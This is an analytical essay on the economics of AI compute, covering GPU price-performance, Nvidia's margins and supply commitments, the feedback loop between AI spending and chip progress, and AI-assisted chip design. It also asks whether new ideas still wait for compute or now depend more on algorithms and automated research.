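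*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 whole systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months, according to Epoch AI. Performance therefore grew 2.52-fold a year and cost 1.90-fold, so performance per dollar improved by 33% a year, the same rate as for the 470 GPUs.

Number formats also affect the 49% for recent purchases, even though Epoch multiplies performance by the number of bits. Epoch counts each chip at its best format, so it treats the B300 as about 1.5 times as fast as the B200, based on FP4, although the B300 is no faster in FP16. Measured in FP16, price-performance would have risen about 1.5-fold in the year to the end of 2025, compared with 1.8-fold in Epoch's data. A buyer who needed 16-bit arithmetic would have got slightly better value from the older B200.

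A 2019 study by Asya Bergal, cited by Epoch AI, also found that the growth rate depended on the number format. GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16, and every 1.8 years in FP16 with circuits that multiply and add in one step. Epoch had little confidence in the last figure because it appeared to rest on only nine data points.

### Who kept the gains?

Sellers' margins also complicate the comparison, because rising margins can keep performance per dollar flat for buyers even while engineers make rapid progress. A chip's price is its direct cost divided by (1 − gross margin). Nvidia's average margin rose from 58.8% in fiscal 2017 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026, so its average price rose from 2.4 to 3.5 times direct cost. If the margin had stayed at 58.8%, the B300's price would have been about 30% lower, and FP16 speed per dollar would have improved by 45%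 a year instead of 39%. This correction is probably too large, because Nvidia sold mostly gaming products in fiscal 2017 and the P100 likely had a higher margin than the company average.

Margins matter even more when comparing Nvidia with Google. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on a TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. But Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU. If Google sold the TPU v6e at Nvidia's 71.1% margin, the 5.9 would fall to about 1.7, below the GB300's 2.3. Google therefore benefits from its own chip largely because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

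Companies that rent their chips may see none of this improvement in price-performance. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its price for reserving an H100, a chip released in 2022, by 15% between August and October 2026, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour. Epoch's price-performance series doesn't include this increase because it uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025.

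### Would chips have improved as much anyway?

Keeping price-performance growing at 39% a year may have been harder after 2016 than before. CPU progress had slowed so much by 2017 that John Hennessy and David Patterson, two leading computer architects whom Dean cites, expected the next doubling of performance to take 20 years. If GPUs had slowed as much, AI's price-performance would hardly have grown.

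Progress in gaming cards did slow, though not that badly. The RTX 5080, released in January 2025 at $999, does about 56 trillion FP32 operations per second. After inflation, that is five times the speed per dollar of the GTX 1080, a gain of 20% a year, which is less than half the rate of the decade before the GTX 1080. An AI researcher who had kept using gaming cards for FP32 would have fared much worse than one who bought AI accelerators and switched to shorter numbers. On this comparison, AI spending and AI's ability to use less precise arithmetic together added roughly 20 percentage points to the annual growth in speed per dollar.

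However, gaming cards since 2016 are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without AI spending. AI buyers have competed with gamers for memory, and may have drawn Nvidia's engineers away from games. Both would make gaming cards worse, so the comparison would overstate the effect of AI spending. On the other hand, the RTX 5080 has Tensor Cores, which came from AI and which the FP32 comparison leaves out.

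The timing makes it harder to credit AI's own money with the rise in training compute. Spending per model began to grow about threefold a year around 2010, when the chips were still gaming cards and data centres contributed little to Nvidia's revenue. Cheap gaming cards may have helped start this growth, because when a record-setting model needed only two of them, almost any company or well-funded laboratory could afford to spend several times as much on the next one.

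Growth at that rate eventually becomes expensive. AlexNet's two GTX 580s cost about $1,200. Tripling that sum every year from 2012 to 2026 gives $5.7 billion, which no university and few research departments could pay. Only companies that expected to earn the money back from AI could have continued the trend this far. So AI's revenue and prospects explain how fourfold growth lasted better than they explain how it began.

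Technology companies may not sustain this growth in spending much longer. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made capital investments of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their investment came to 2.3% of US GDP, though not all of it went on AI or was spent in the US. If their investment grew 2.9-fold a year, it would reach about 7% of GDP after one year and 19% after two, so spending growth has to slow soon. If spending stopped growing, compute purchases would grow only as fast as price-performance, which is about 40–50% a year on recent trends.

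## How does chip supply respond when AI is the main customer?

A company with a better AI model can earn more from it, attract more investment and buy more chips. Larger orders also pay for research into better chips. Both make it easier to train the next model. In NVIDIA's results for the quarter to October 2025, Huang called this "the virtuous cycle of AI". This loop can make compute grow faster than chips improve, but it works slowly because chips, factories and power supplies take years to build. If AI earnings fall, the same loop can reduce investment and chip orders.

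### A simple model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose chips give g more calculations per dollar each year, and the money available for chips is proportional to past compute raised to the power β. If β is 0.5, AI companies that have had four times as much compute can raise twice as much money. Compute then grows at a rate n, the sum of the improvement in chips and the growth in spending:

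n = g + βn, so n = g/(1 − β)

These rates are continuous, so 0.3 means growth by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, a year. That is close to the measured improvement in price-performance.

| β | Growth rate of compute (with g = 0.3) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.32 |

With β at 0.5, feedback doubles the growth rate. As β approaches 1 the rate rises without limit, and above 1 growth keeps accelerating.

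Nobody knows the true value of β. It would have to be about 0.78 to reproduce the fourfold yearly growth in training compute from 2010 to 2022, but that calculation would give the same result if companies had raised their spending for reasons unrelated to the success of earlier models. Google and Microsoft could pay for large training runs out of advertising and software sales, so the historical growth rate is weak evidence of how strong the loop is.

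In this model, delays slow the approach to the final growth rate but do not change the rate itself. If β is 0.5 and spending responds one cycle late, a growth rate that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.45 after one cycle, 0.525 after two and 0.56 after three. Reaching 0.56 takes three years with one-year cycles and nine years with three-year cycles.

If spending hits a ceiling, the compute sold each year immediately goes back to growing at g. Growth in the installed stock slows more gradually, because the large purchases of previous years are still in use. If chips drop out of use at a rate of 0.3 a year, the stock's growth rate falls from 0.6 to 0.43 after one year, 0.37 after two and 0.33 after three.

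The model treats g as fixed, so it leaves out any effect of AI's money on how fast chips improve.

### Do bigger markets bring better products?

Economists call it induced innovation when demand or prices steer research. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two forces. The market size effect favours technologies that work with something abundant, because more people will buy them. The price effect favours technologies that save something scarce and expensive. In AI chips, a large market made Tensor Cores worth designing, and the high price of memory makes it worthwhile to use number formats that take up less of it.

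Measuring the market size effect is difficult because better products also create larger markets. Nvidia's AI sales grew partly because its chips improved, so a correlation between sales and progress doesn't show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by studying medicines. As American baby boomers aged, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by the middle-aged grew, independently of any improvement in the drugs.

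Their theory starts from companies that can freely enter research on any drug. Each dollar of research produces δ innovations, and the owner of the best drug earns a profit of π a year until somebody replaces it. If replacements arrive at rate n and the interest rate is r, owning the best drug is worth V = π/(r + n). Companies keep adding research until a dollar of it is worth exactly a dollar, or δV = 1. Solving for n gives:

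n = δπ − r

So innovation rises with profit, and profit rises with the size of the market.

Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in a drug's potential market, meaning the number and income of people in the relevant age groups, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales were also roughly 4% higher, so innovation grew about in proportion to sales. Companies seemed to anticipate changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead, which makes sense when a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval.

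A later paper, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response. It estimated that a 1% larger expected market brings only 0.23% more innovation, so doubling the market would bring 17% more new drugs instead of 100% more. Dubois and colleagues consider this low figure plausible if approval is getting more expensive and the easiest drugs have already been found.

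The response could be stronger for chips than for drugs, because chip designers do not need years of clinical trials, or weaker, because Nvidia has far fewer competitors than the free-entry theory assumes. The record so far looks more like the weaker estimate. Nvidia's research budget grew about 14-fold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2026, while FP16 speed per dollar improved at around 40% a year, much as FP32 speed per dollar had when gamers were the main customers. It is too early to judge the full response. Nvidia released Blackwell in 2024 and must have designed much of it before ChatGPT came out, so chips shaped by the boom are only now arriving.

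### Research spending in Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the loop into a model of the whole world economy. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates work, automated work raises output, and part of the output goes back into compute. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes progress in hardware with this equation:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

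H is the number of calculations per year that a dollar of hardware buys, I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent progress. The exponent λ, 0.14 by default, sets how much extra research money helps. The exponent φ, 0.077 by default, makes each further improvement harder than the last. Epoch AI starts with industry-wide research spending of $100 billion a year and hardware that improves by 27.5% a year.

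Doubling the research budget multiplies the rate of hardware improvement by 2^0.14, or 1.10, raising it from 27.5% to about 30% a year. Spending ten times as much raises it to 38%. Epoch AI also assumes that progress slows as hardware approaches a physical limit of 100,000 times its present efficiency. On these assumptions, AI's money mainly keeps progress from slowing down. With the default values, if research spending grows 35% a year, it is 20 times as high after a decade, but hardware is then improving by about 26% a year, slightly more slowly than at the start.

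The small exponent is based on little evidence. Epoch AI took a value of 0.4 for the returns to researchers' work from Stockfish, a computer chess program, because the data for it were by far the best available. It multiplied this by 0.35 because extra money does not translate fully into extra research work. Users of the model can choose any exponent from 0.0625 to 1. At 1, doubling the research budget would double the rate of improvement, and the loop would be far stronger.

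Rapid expansion is also expensive in GATE. The average cost of new compute is ((1 + x)^χ − 1)/(χx) times its normal price, where x is the ratio of new compute to the existing stock, multiplied by a constant a. The default for χ is 4. Taking a = 1 for illustration, adding 10% to the stock costs 1.16 times the normal price, and doubling it costs 3.75 times. Growing it 3.3-fold, about as fast as the world's AI compute has grown, would cost nearly 13 times the normal price. No such price increase occurred. AI companies were able to take over wafers, memory and packaging that others had been using, so the formula may fit better in future, when there is less capacity left to take.

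Despite these brakes, the optimal spending on compute in GATE may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. With the default settings, it jumps immediately to 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts optimal investment even higher, at $25 trillion for 2025 alone. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was a $500 billion commitment. In GATE, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year during the period of automation.

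These figures follow largely from two assumptions. The first is that a single planner invests for the benefit of all consumers, whereas a real company receives only part of the benefit and has competitors to consider. The second is that enough compute and better algorithms will eventually automate any task, without extra equipment such as robots, which makes the reward for investing very large and nearly certain. An optional setting in GATE adds uncertainty, which tends to reduce and delay investment. Epoch AI calls some of the predictions unrealistic and advises against reading them as precise forecasts. The research equation is more useful here than the headline numbers because it shows how the loop could greatly increase the quantity of chips without making them improve much faster.

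### When AI does the research itself

So far AI has only paid for chips. It could also design and make them, which would add a second kind of feedback. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two such feedback loops for hardware and one for software.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Better chips then run more and better AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also increase the number of chips by building and running the factories, mining the materials and making more robots.

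Either loop would speed up progress at first, but progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research were high enough. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and colleagues (2025) define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose r is 2 and AI researchers do all the work. When cumulative research doubles, chips become four times as good and can run four times as many researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but with four times as many researchers it takes half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

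For chip technology, they arrive at r in four steps:

1. Historically, each doubling of all research inputs brought about five doublings of calculations per dollar.
2. Human thought makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, and the rest includes equipment and experiments, which lowers r to about 3.
3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable researchers, which raises r to about 6.
4. The easiest improvements are running out, which brings it back down to about 4.

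They reduce the estimate further, without giving a number, because experts believe today's chip technology is approaching its limits. They still judge r to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating at roughly 65%. For chip production, they put the chance at 80%. They argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that better robot designs would increase output further. All these odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

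The estimates depend heavily on whether one counts researchers or money. GATE uses the same historical evidence on hardware, but its factor of 0.35 reduces five doublings per doubling of research to 1.8 per doubling of research spending. Data on Nvidia alone suggest a still lower ratio of 1.1. Its research budget doubled 3.8 times in the decade to fiscal 2026, while FP16 speed per dollar doubled 4.2 times from the P100 to the B300. That ratio is probably too low for the whole industry, because Nvidia's budget also covers networking and software and has grown much faster than other chip companies' budgets. All three figures are above 1, but only the highest leaves much room for the downward adjustments that Davidson and colleagues make.

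Time also limits both loops. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months, whereas bringing new technology into chip factories and producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building factories takes years. They therefore expect software to be automated first and chip production last. Chip research is also harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside a few companies, and experiments have to be physical.

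Chip technology could improve by an estimated factor of about 100 within the current type of chip, and by about a million before reaching a limit set by thermodynamics. Using all the energy that could practically be captured on Earth would allow about 100,000 times as much chip production. If those estimates are anywhere near right, physical limits will not restrain the loops for many years.

### What AI already does in chip design

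AI now helps with many steps of chip design, but engineers still decide what a chip is for and how its main parts fit together.

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed example of using AI to design chips. It arranges the blocks of a chip by trial and error, learning from a score for each finished layout. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it produces layouts as good as or better than human ones in hours instead of weeks or months, and Google used it for three generations of its TPU. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and found that it usually did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, also criticised Google's evidence. Google replied that the San Diego group had skipped the system's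 preliminary training and given it too little computing power, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the TPU layouts are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it helps, but not that it beats every other method.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses a language model to write and improve programs, and automatic tests to select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit for a coming TPU. Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. Google did not say how much faster either change made the whole TPU.

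Other reports on AI in chip design include figures. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night* covers an interview in which Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, described two of the company's tools. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* covers tools from Synopsys and the University of California, Berkeley. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) at UCLA tested AI agents on 11 design tasks in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*

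| Tool | Task | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| NVCell (Nvidia) | Adapting 2,500–3,000 small standard circuits to a new manufacturing process | One night on one GPU, instead of ten months for eight people |
| Prefix RL (Nvidia) | Designing circuits by trial and error | 20–30% better than human designs |
| DSO.ai (Synopsys) | Searching for better layouts and settings | Up to 25% less power, over three times the productivity |
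| ArchAgent (Berkeley) | Choosing which data to keep in fast memory | 5.3% faster on Google's server workloads, after two days of searching |
| AHRR (UCLA) | Writing circuits for reconfigurable chips | 2.6 times faster circuits than agents produce with the usual method |

The largest factor in the table, 2.6, comes from Ding and colleagues' comparison of two ways of using AI agents. It does not measure how the agents would do against experienced engineers. In the usual method, an agent writes the detailed code that describes a circuit. In the better one, it first writes a program in a more abstract language, uses software to turn this into a circuit, and then refines the result.

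Improving one part of a chip also improves the whole chip by a smaller percentage. If a type of circuit takes up 10% of a chip and AI makes it 25% smaller, the chip shrinks by 2.5%. It can also be hard to improve on designs that many people have already optimised. In its later results, ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain 0.9% on an older, heavily studied set of test programs.

NVCell saves about 80 months of one engineer's time. At an assumed $500,000 a year per engineer, that is about $3.3 million, which is trivial next to Nvidia's research budget. Moving to a new manufacturing process sooner could be worth far more, if the ten months it saves were holding up the rest of the design.

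Agents are also taking on whole designs. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites a report by the Verkor team that an agent built an inference accelerator in 80 hours. In late August 2026, Architect Labs announced a chip developed almost entirely by AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. A leading GPU is a far larger project. Huy Đức's *AI có thể rút ngắn 10 tháng làm việc của kỹ sư* reports that Dally would like to tell an AI to design a new GPU, but says Nvidia is still a long way from that. For now, AI seems to make chip companies more productive without replacing them, so the chip-technology loop has started but is still weak.

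### Years between an order and a chip

Chipmakers cannot immediately produce more chips when customers spend more. The next table gives typical lead times. The time to build a factory comes from *GATE*, and the other figures are rough industry values.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Designing a leading accelerator | 2–4 years |
| Making and packaging an order in an existing factory | About half a year |
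| Adding packaging lines | 1–2 years |
| Building a chip factory | 1.6–2.2 years, then a year or more to reach full output |
| Connecting a large data centre to new power | 2–7 years |

Some of these steps can overlap, and some buyers find ways around them. Google completed its first TPU in 15 months because it was a simple chip made with an older process, and several AI companies have installed their own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. But avoiding one delay often leads to another, since turbine makers also have long order books and a data centre with power may still have to wait for memory.

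TSMC told investors in January 2026 that its planned investment for the year would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to the next. It was building for 2028 and 2029. Memory makers face similar delays, and they also have reason to be cautious because a factory built for an AI boom could open after the boom has ended. They lost billions of dollars in 2023, when demand for phones and PCs fell after they had expanded.

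Until new capacity opens, part of any extra spending only raises prices. In the illustrative model with β at 0.5, if a 10% increase in spending buys only 7% more compute because sellers charge more, growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.46. The sellers' higher profits may pay for more factories later, which would make part of this loss temporary.

Nvidia has responded by promising to buy parts years in advance. Its commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion in late October, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia attributes most of the latest increase to multiyear agreements for memory. It may also prepay suppliers or otherwise help them finance new capacity. Of the $390 billion, $69 billion is due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal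 2029 and $26 billion later.

Nvidia has promised to buy nearly everything it would need to meet its own forecast for fiscal 2028, before customers have bought the products. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $420 billion, and it expects 75% growth the following year, to about $735 billion. At the gross margin of 72–73% that Nvidia forecasts, making those products would cost about $200 billion, close to the $203 billion it has committed to spend.

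Firm orders of this size are probably the fastest way to get cautious suppliers to build. Gamers do not order graphics cards three years ahead, so chip makers had to guess what the games market would want. AI's largest buyers can sign contracts that let suppliers borrow and build, but these contracts also shift much of the risk of a slump from the memory makers to Nvidia.

### What a slump would do

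The games market was a great help to early AI because demand for gaming chips did not depend on whether AI worked. If neural networks had failed in 2013, Nvidia would have kept improving its GPUs for gamers. AI researchers had benefited from a similar arrangement when the Lisp machine market collapsed, because ordinary workstations kept getting faster. In 2026, a fall in AI demand would also cut the income that pays for better AI chips.

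Nvidia could keep up its research through a moderate slump. At fiscal 2026's gross margin of 71%, sales of about $26 billion would have covered that year's research budget, and actual sales were more than eight times as high. Nvidia also raised research spending by 6% in fiscal 2010, when its revenue fell by 3%, and by 19% in fiscal 2020, when its revenue fell by 7%. Those declines were small, however, and Nvidia did not then have hundreds of billions of dollars of parts on order.

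Those orders could turn a fall in sales into a serious shortage of cash. Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, or $44 billion a year at that rate. Adding the $203 billion of purchases due in fiscal 2028 brings the total to $247 billion. If sales that year fell more than about 40% below their fiscal 2027 level and Nvidia could not postpone any deliveries, it would spend more than it took in. It could cover the difference for some time, having earned $65.3 billion in the October 2026 quarter, and could sell leftover parts later, though parts for one generation of chips lose value quickly once the next arrives.

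If data-centre sales disappeared, Nvidia would still have its other businesses, which took in $8.2 billion in the October quarter, a rate of about $33 billion a year. If Nvidia spent 27% of that on research, the same share of revenue as in fiscal 2016, its research budget would be about $9 billion a year. That is a third of what it spends now, but seven times what it spent in fiscal 2016. Chips would keep improving, though probably more for games and robots than for training large models.

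If AI spending fell, the slowdown in chip improvement would again depend on the returns to research. With GATE's default exponent, halving the world's spending on hardware research would reduce yearly improvement only from 27.5% to 25%. So if extra AI money has done little to speed up chip improvement, losing some of it should not slow improvement much either. It would have a far larger effect on the number of new chips made.

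Financial links between chip sellers and their customers could make a slump worse. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October 2026, with $44.2 billion in listed companies and $65.5 billion mostly in private ones. Some of these companies buy Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia gets the $10 billion back as revenue. At a 75% gross margin, it has in effect exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for a $10 billion stake. This is a good bargain if the AI company succeeds. If it fails, Nvidia loses the value of the stake and a customer whose orders had made demand look stronger than it was.

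Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Of this, $105 billion is credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A further $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies promise them a minimum income from renting out Nvidia's chips and give Nvidia a share of anything above it. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* notes that such deals secure customers and power but expose Nvidia to the risk that its partners cannot pay. Nvidia could survive the total loss of its investments, which would cost it less than two quarters' profit at the October rate. The danger is that investment losses, defaults on the obligations it has guaranteed, unsold parts and lower sales would probably all come at once.

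AI companies have also made large spending commitments. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The commitments are less alarming because revenue is growing quickly, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But if growth stopped, Anthropic could not pay, and the cloud companies and chip makers that had built capacity for it would bear the loss.

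A slump would still leave existing chips and factories intact. Creditors of a bankrupt AI company would sell or rent out its GPUs, not scrap them. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies cheaply bought capacity on optical cables that failed firms had laid. Chips don't stay useful for as long as cables, which last for decades. In GATE, the compute stock shrinks at 30% a year without new purchases, so half would be gone after 2.3 years. That rate may be too high for a slump, because much of the 30% comes from better chips making old ones uneconomic, which would happen more slowly if fewer new chips appeared. Amazon could still raise the rental price of H100s in 2026, four years after their release.

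Factories last longer than chips, and many have other customers. If AI demand fell, phone and PC buyers would keep most of the production lines for the most advanced logic chips busy and continue to pay for new processes, because AI used only about 12% of those wafers in 2025. Packaging lines would lose more business, as AI accounts for most of their work. Almost all HBM goes to AI too, but memory makers could switch much of that capacity back to ordinary memory for PCs, phones and games consoles, producing about three gigabytes of it for each gigabyte of HBM they gave up.

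## Does AI-funded compute change how long ideas wait?

Researchers often have ideas that they can't test because they lack the compute. The formula for how long CPUs would have taken to catch up with gaming GPUs also gives the wait in years for such an idea, if it needs K times the compute they have and the compute they can get grows at a continuous rate g:

t = ln K / g

For K = 1,000, ln K is about 6.9. A laboratory with a fixed budget has to wait for chips to become better value, which happens at a rate of about 0.3 a year, so its wait is about 6.9 / 0.3 = 23 years. Growth in AI spending shortens the wait for ideas that get a share of the money.

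| What the idea can draw on | Yearly growth | Rate g | Wait for 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed budget and better chips | 1.35× | 0.30 | 23 years |
| A constant share of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 0.92 | 7.5 years |
| The budget of a leading training run | 4–5× | 1.4–1.6 | 4–5 years |
| A constant share of chips sold, plus better algorithms | 8.8× | 2.2 | 3.2 years |

The last row uses an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) that better algorithms make each unit of training compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. Those gains come from people improving methods that are already popular, so an unusual idea may benefit little.

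A rich backer can also end a wait at once. If an experiment would cost C dollars today and the most that anyone will pay is B, the wait is ln(C/B)/g. A student with $10,000 who wants to run a $10 million experiment has a thousandth of the money needed and would wait the full 23 years. A company that likes the idea can pay the $10 million and start immediately. But an experiment 1,000 times the size of a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion, and even the richest companies would probably wait for better chips. So if somebody at a technology company believes in an idea, AI's own money helps most when the company can easily afford to test it but a university can't.

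### A 23-year wait and a three-year wait

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read zip-code digits. AlexNet, a far larger network of the same type, won the ImageNet contest 23 years later. A comparable advance with the transformer took only three years. Google researchers introduced it for translation in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI used it for GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples.

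The 1989 network had about 65,000 connections and went through 7,291 digits 23 times in training. Each connection took six operations per digit, two to compute the answer and four to correct the weights, for a total of about 7 × 10^10 operations. The other figures in the table are published or widely used estimates.

| | Convolutional networks, 1989–2012 | Transformer, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the early network | 7 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
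| Operations to train the later one | 5 × 10^17 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Growth | 7 million-fold | 14,000-fold |
| Growth per year | 2.0× | 24× |

Better hardware can explain nearly all the growth in the first case. LeCun's group trained for three days on a Sun workstation, which must have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained for about twice as long on a PC worth perhaps $2,000.

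In the second case, most of the growth in compute came from spending more money. Google trained the larger version of its original transformer on eight P100s for three and a half days, which would cost about $1,000 at cloud prices. Training GPT-3 cost around $5 million, according to outside estimates. Spending therefore grew about 5,000-fold, while better chips and more efficient use of them contributed only a factor of about 3. If OpenAI had kept to $1,000 and waited for chips to improve at a rate of 0.3 a year, it would have reached GPT-3's compute in about 2049.

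The transformer also had to wait until somebody found a good reason to spend that much. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. A company could use these laws to estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it, which nobody could have done for Bell Labs in 1989.

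Two cases can illustrate the change but can't test it, because they differed in many other ways. Large collections of labelled photographs did not exist until about 2009, whereas the transformer could learn from unlabelled text already on the web. LeCun and Bottou had to write their own neural-network software, but by 2017 anyone could download a good library for free. The field's main conference drew a few hundred people in the late 1980s and about 8,000 in 2017. Any of these differences could have shortened the second wait even if chips and budgets had been the same.

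Hindsight also affects which ideas people choose as examples and which dates they use to measure the wait. LeCun's network could read digits straight away, and the transformer set translation records in its first paper, so neither idea waited at all for those tasks. Mixture of experts, by contrast, a design that uses only part of a network for each input, dates from 1991 but became common in large language models only some 30 years later, when AI had plenty of funding. Examples chosen in hindsight also leave out ideas that are still waiting for compute.

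Hanson (1998) raised a similar problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Moravec had argued that progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition kept pace with computer speed. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need too much computing power, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. Progress on those problems need not follow computer speed.

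### Is compute still what ideas wait for?

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Testing 1,000 ideas at 10^23 operations each uses as much compute as one training run of 10^26, though none of it counts towards the finished model's training compute.

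Part of Kaplan's evidence compares pretraining loss with general ability. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives losses of about 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, a combination of many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. The gains of o1 and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, and from letting the models reason at length. Both methods also use a lot of compute, so the comparison is good evidence against judging models by pretraining alone, but much weaker evidence that compute no longer matters.

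Anthropic co-founder McCandlish expects AI progress to keep accelerating as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

OpenAI's data suggest that progress in pretraining itself has recently sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about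 seven times as fast. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of compute.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) proposes a more specific explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated ideas and a large stock of unused compute at nearly the same time. If that is right, ideas waited for up to two years inside one of the best-funded laboratories in the world because it lacked a large training run that worked, even though it could afford the chips.

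The curve may also be misleading. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026 and attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

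Anthropic's AI progress appears to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main results. Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

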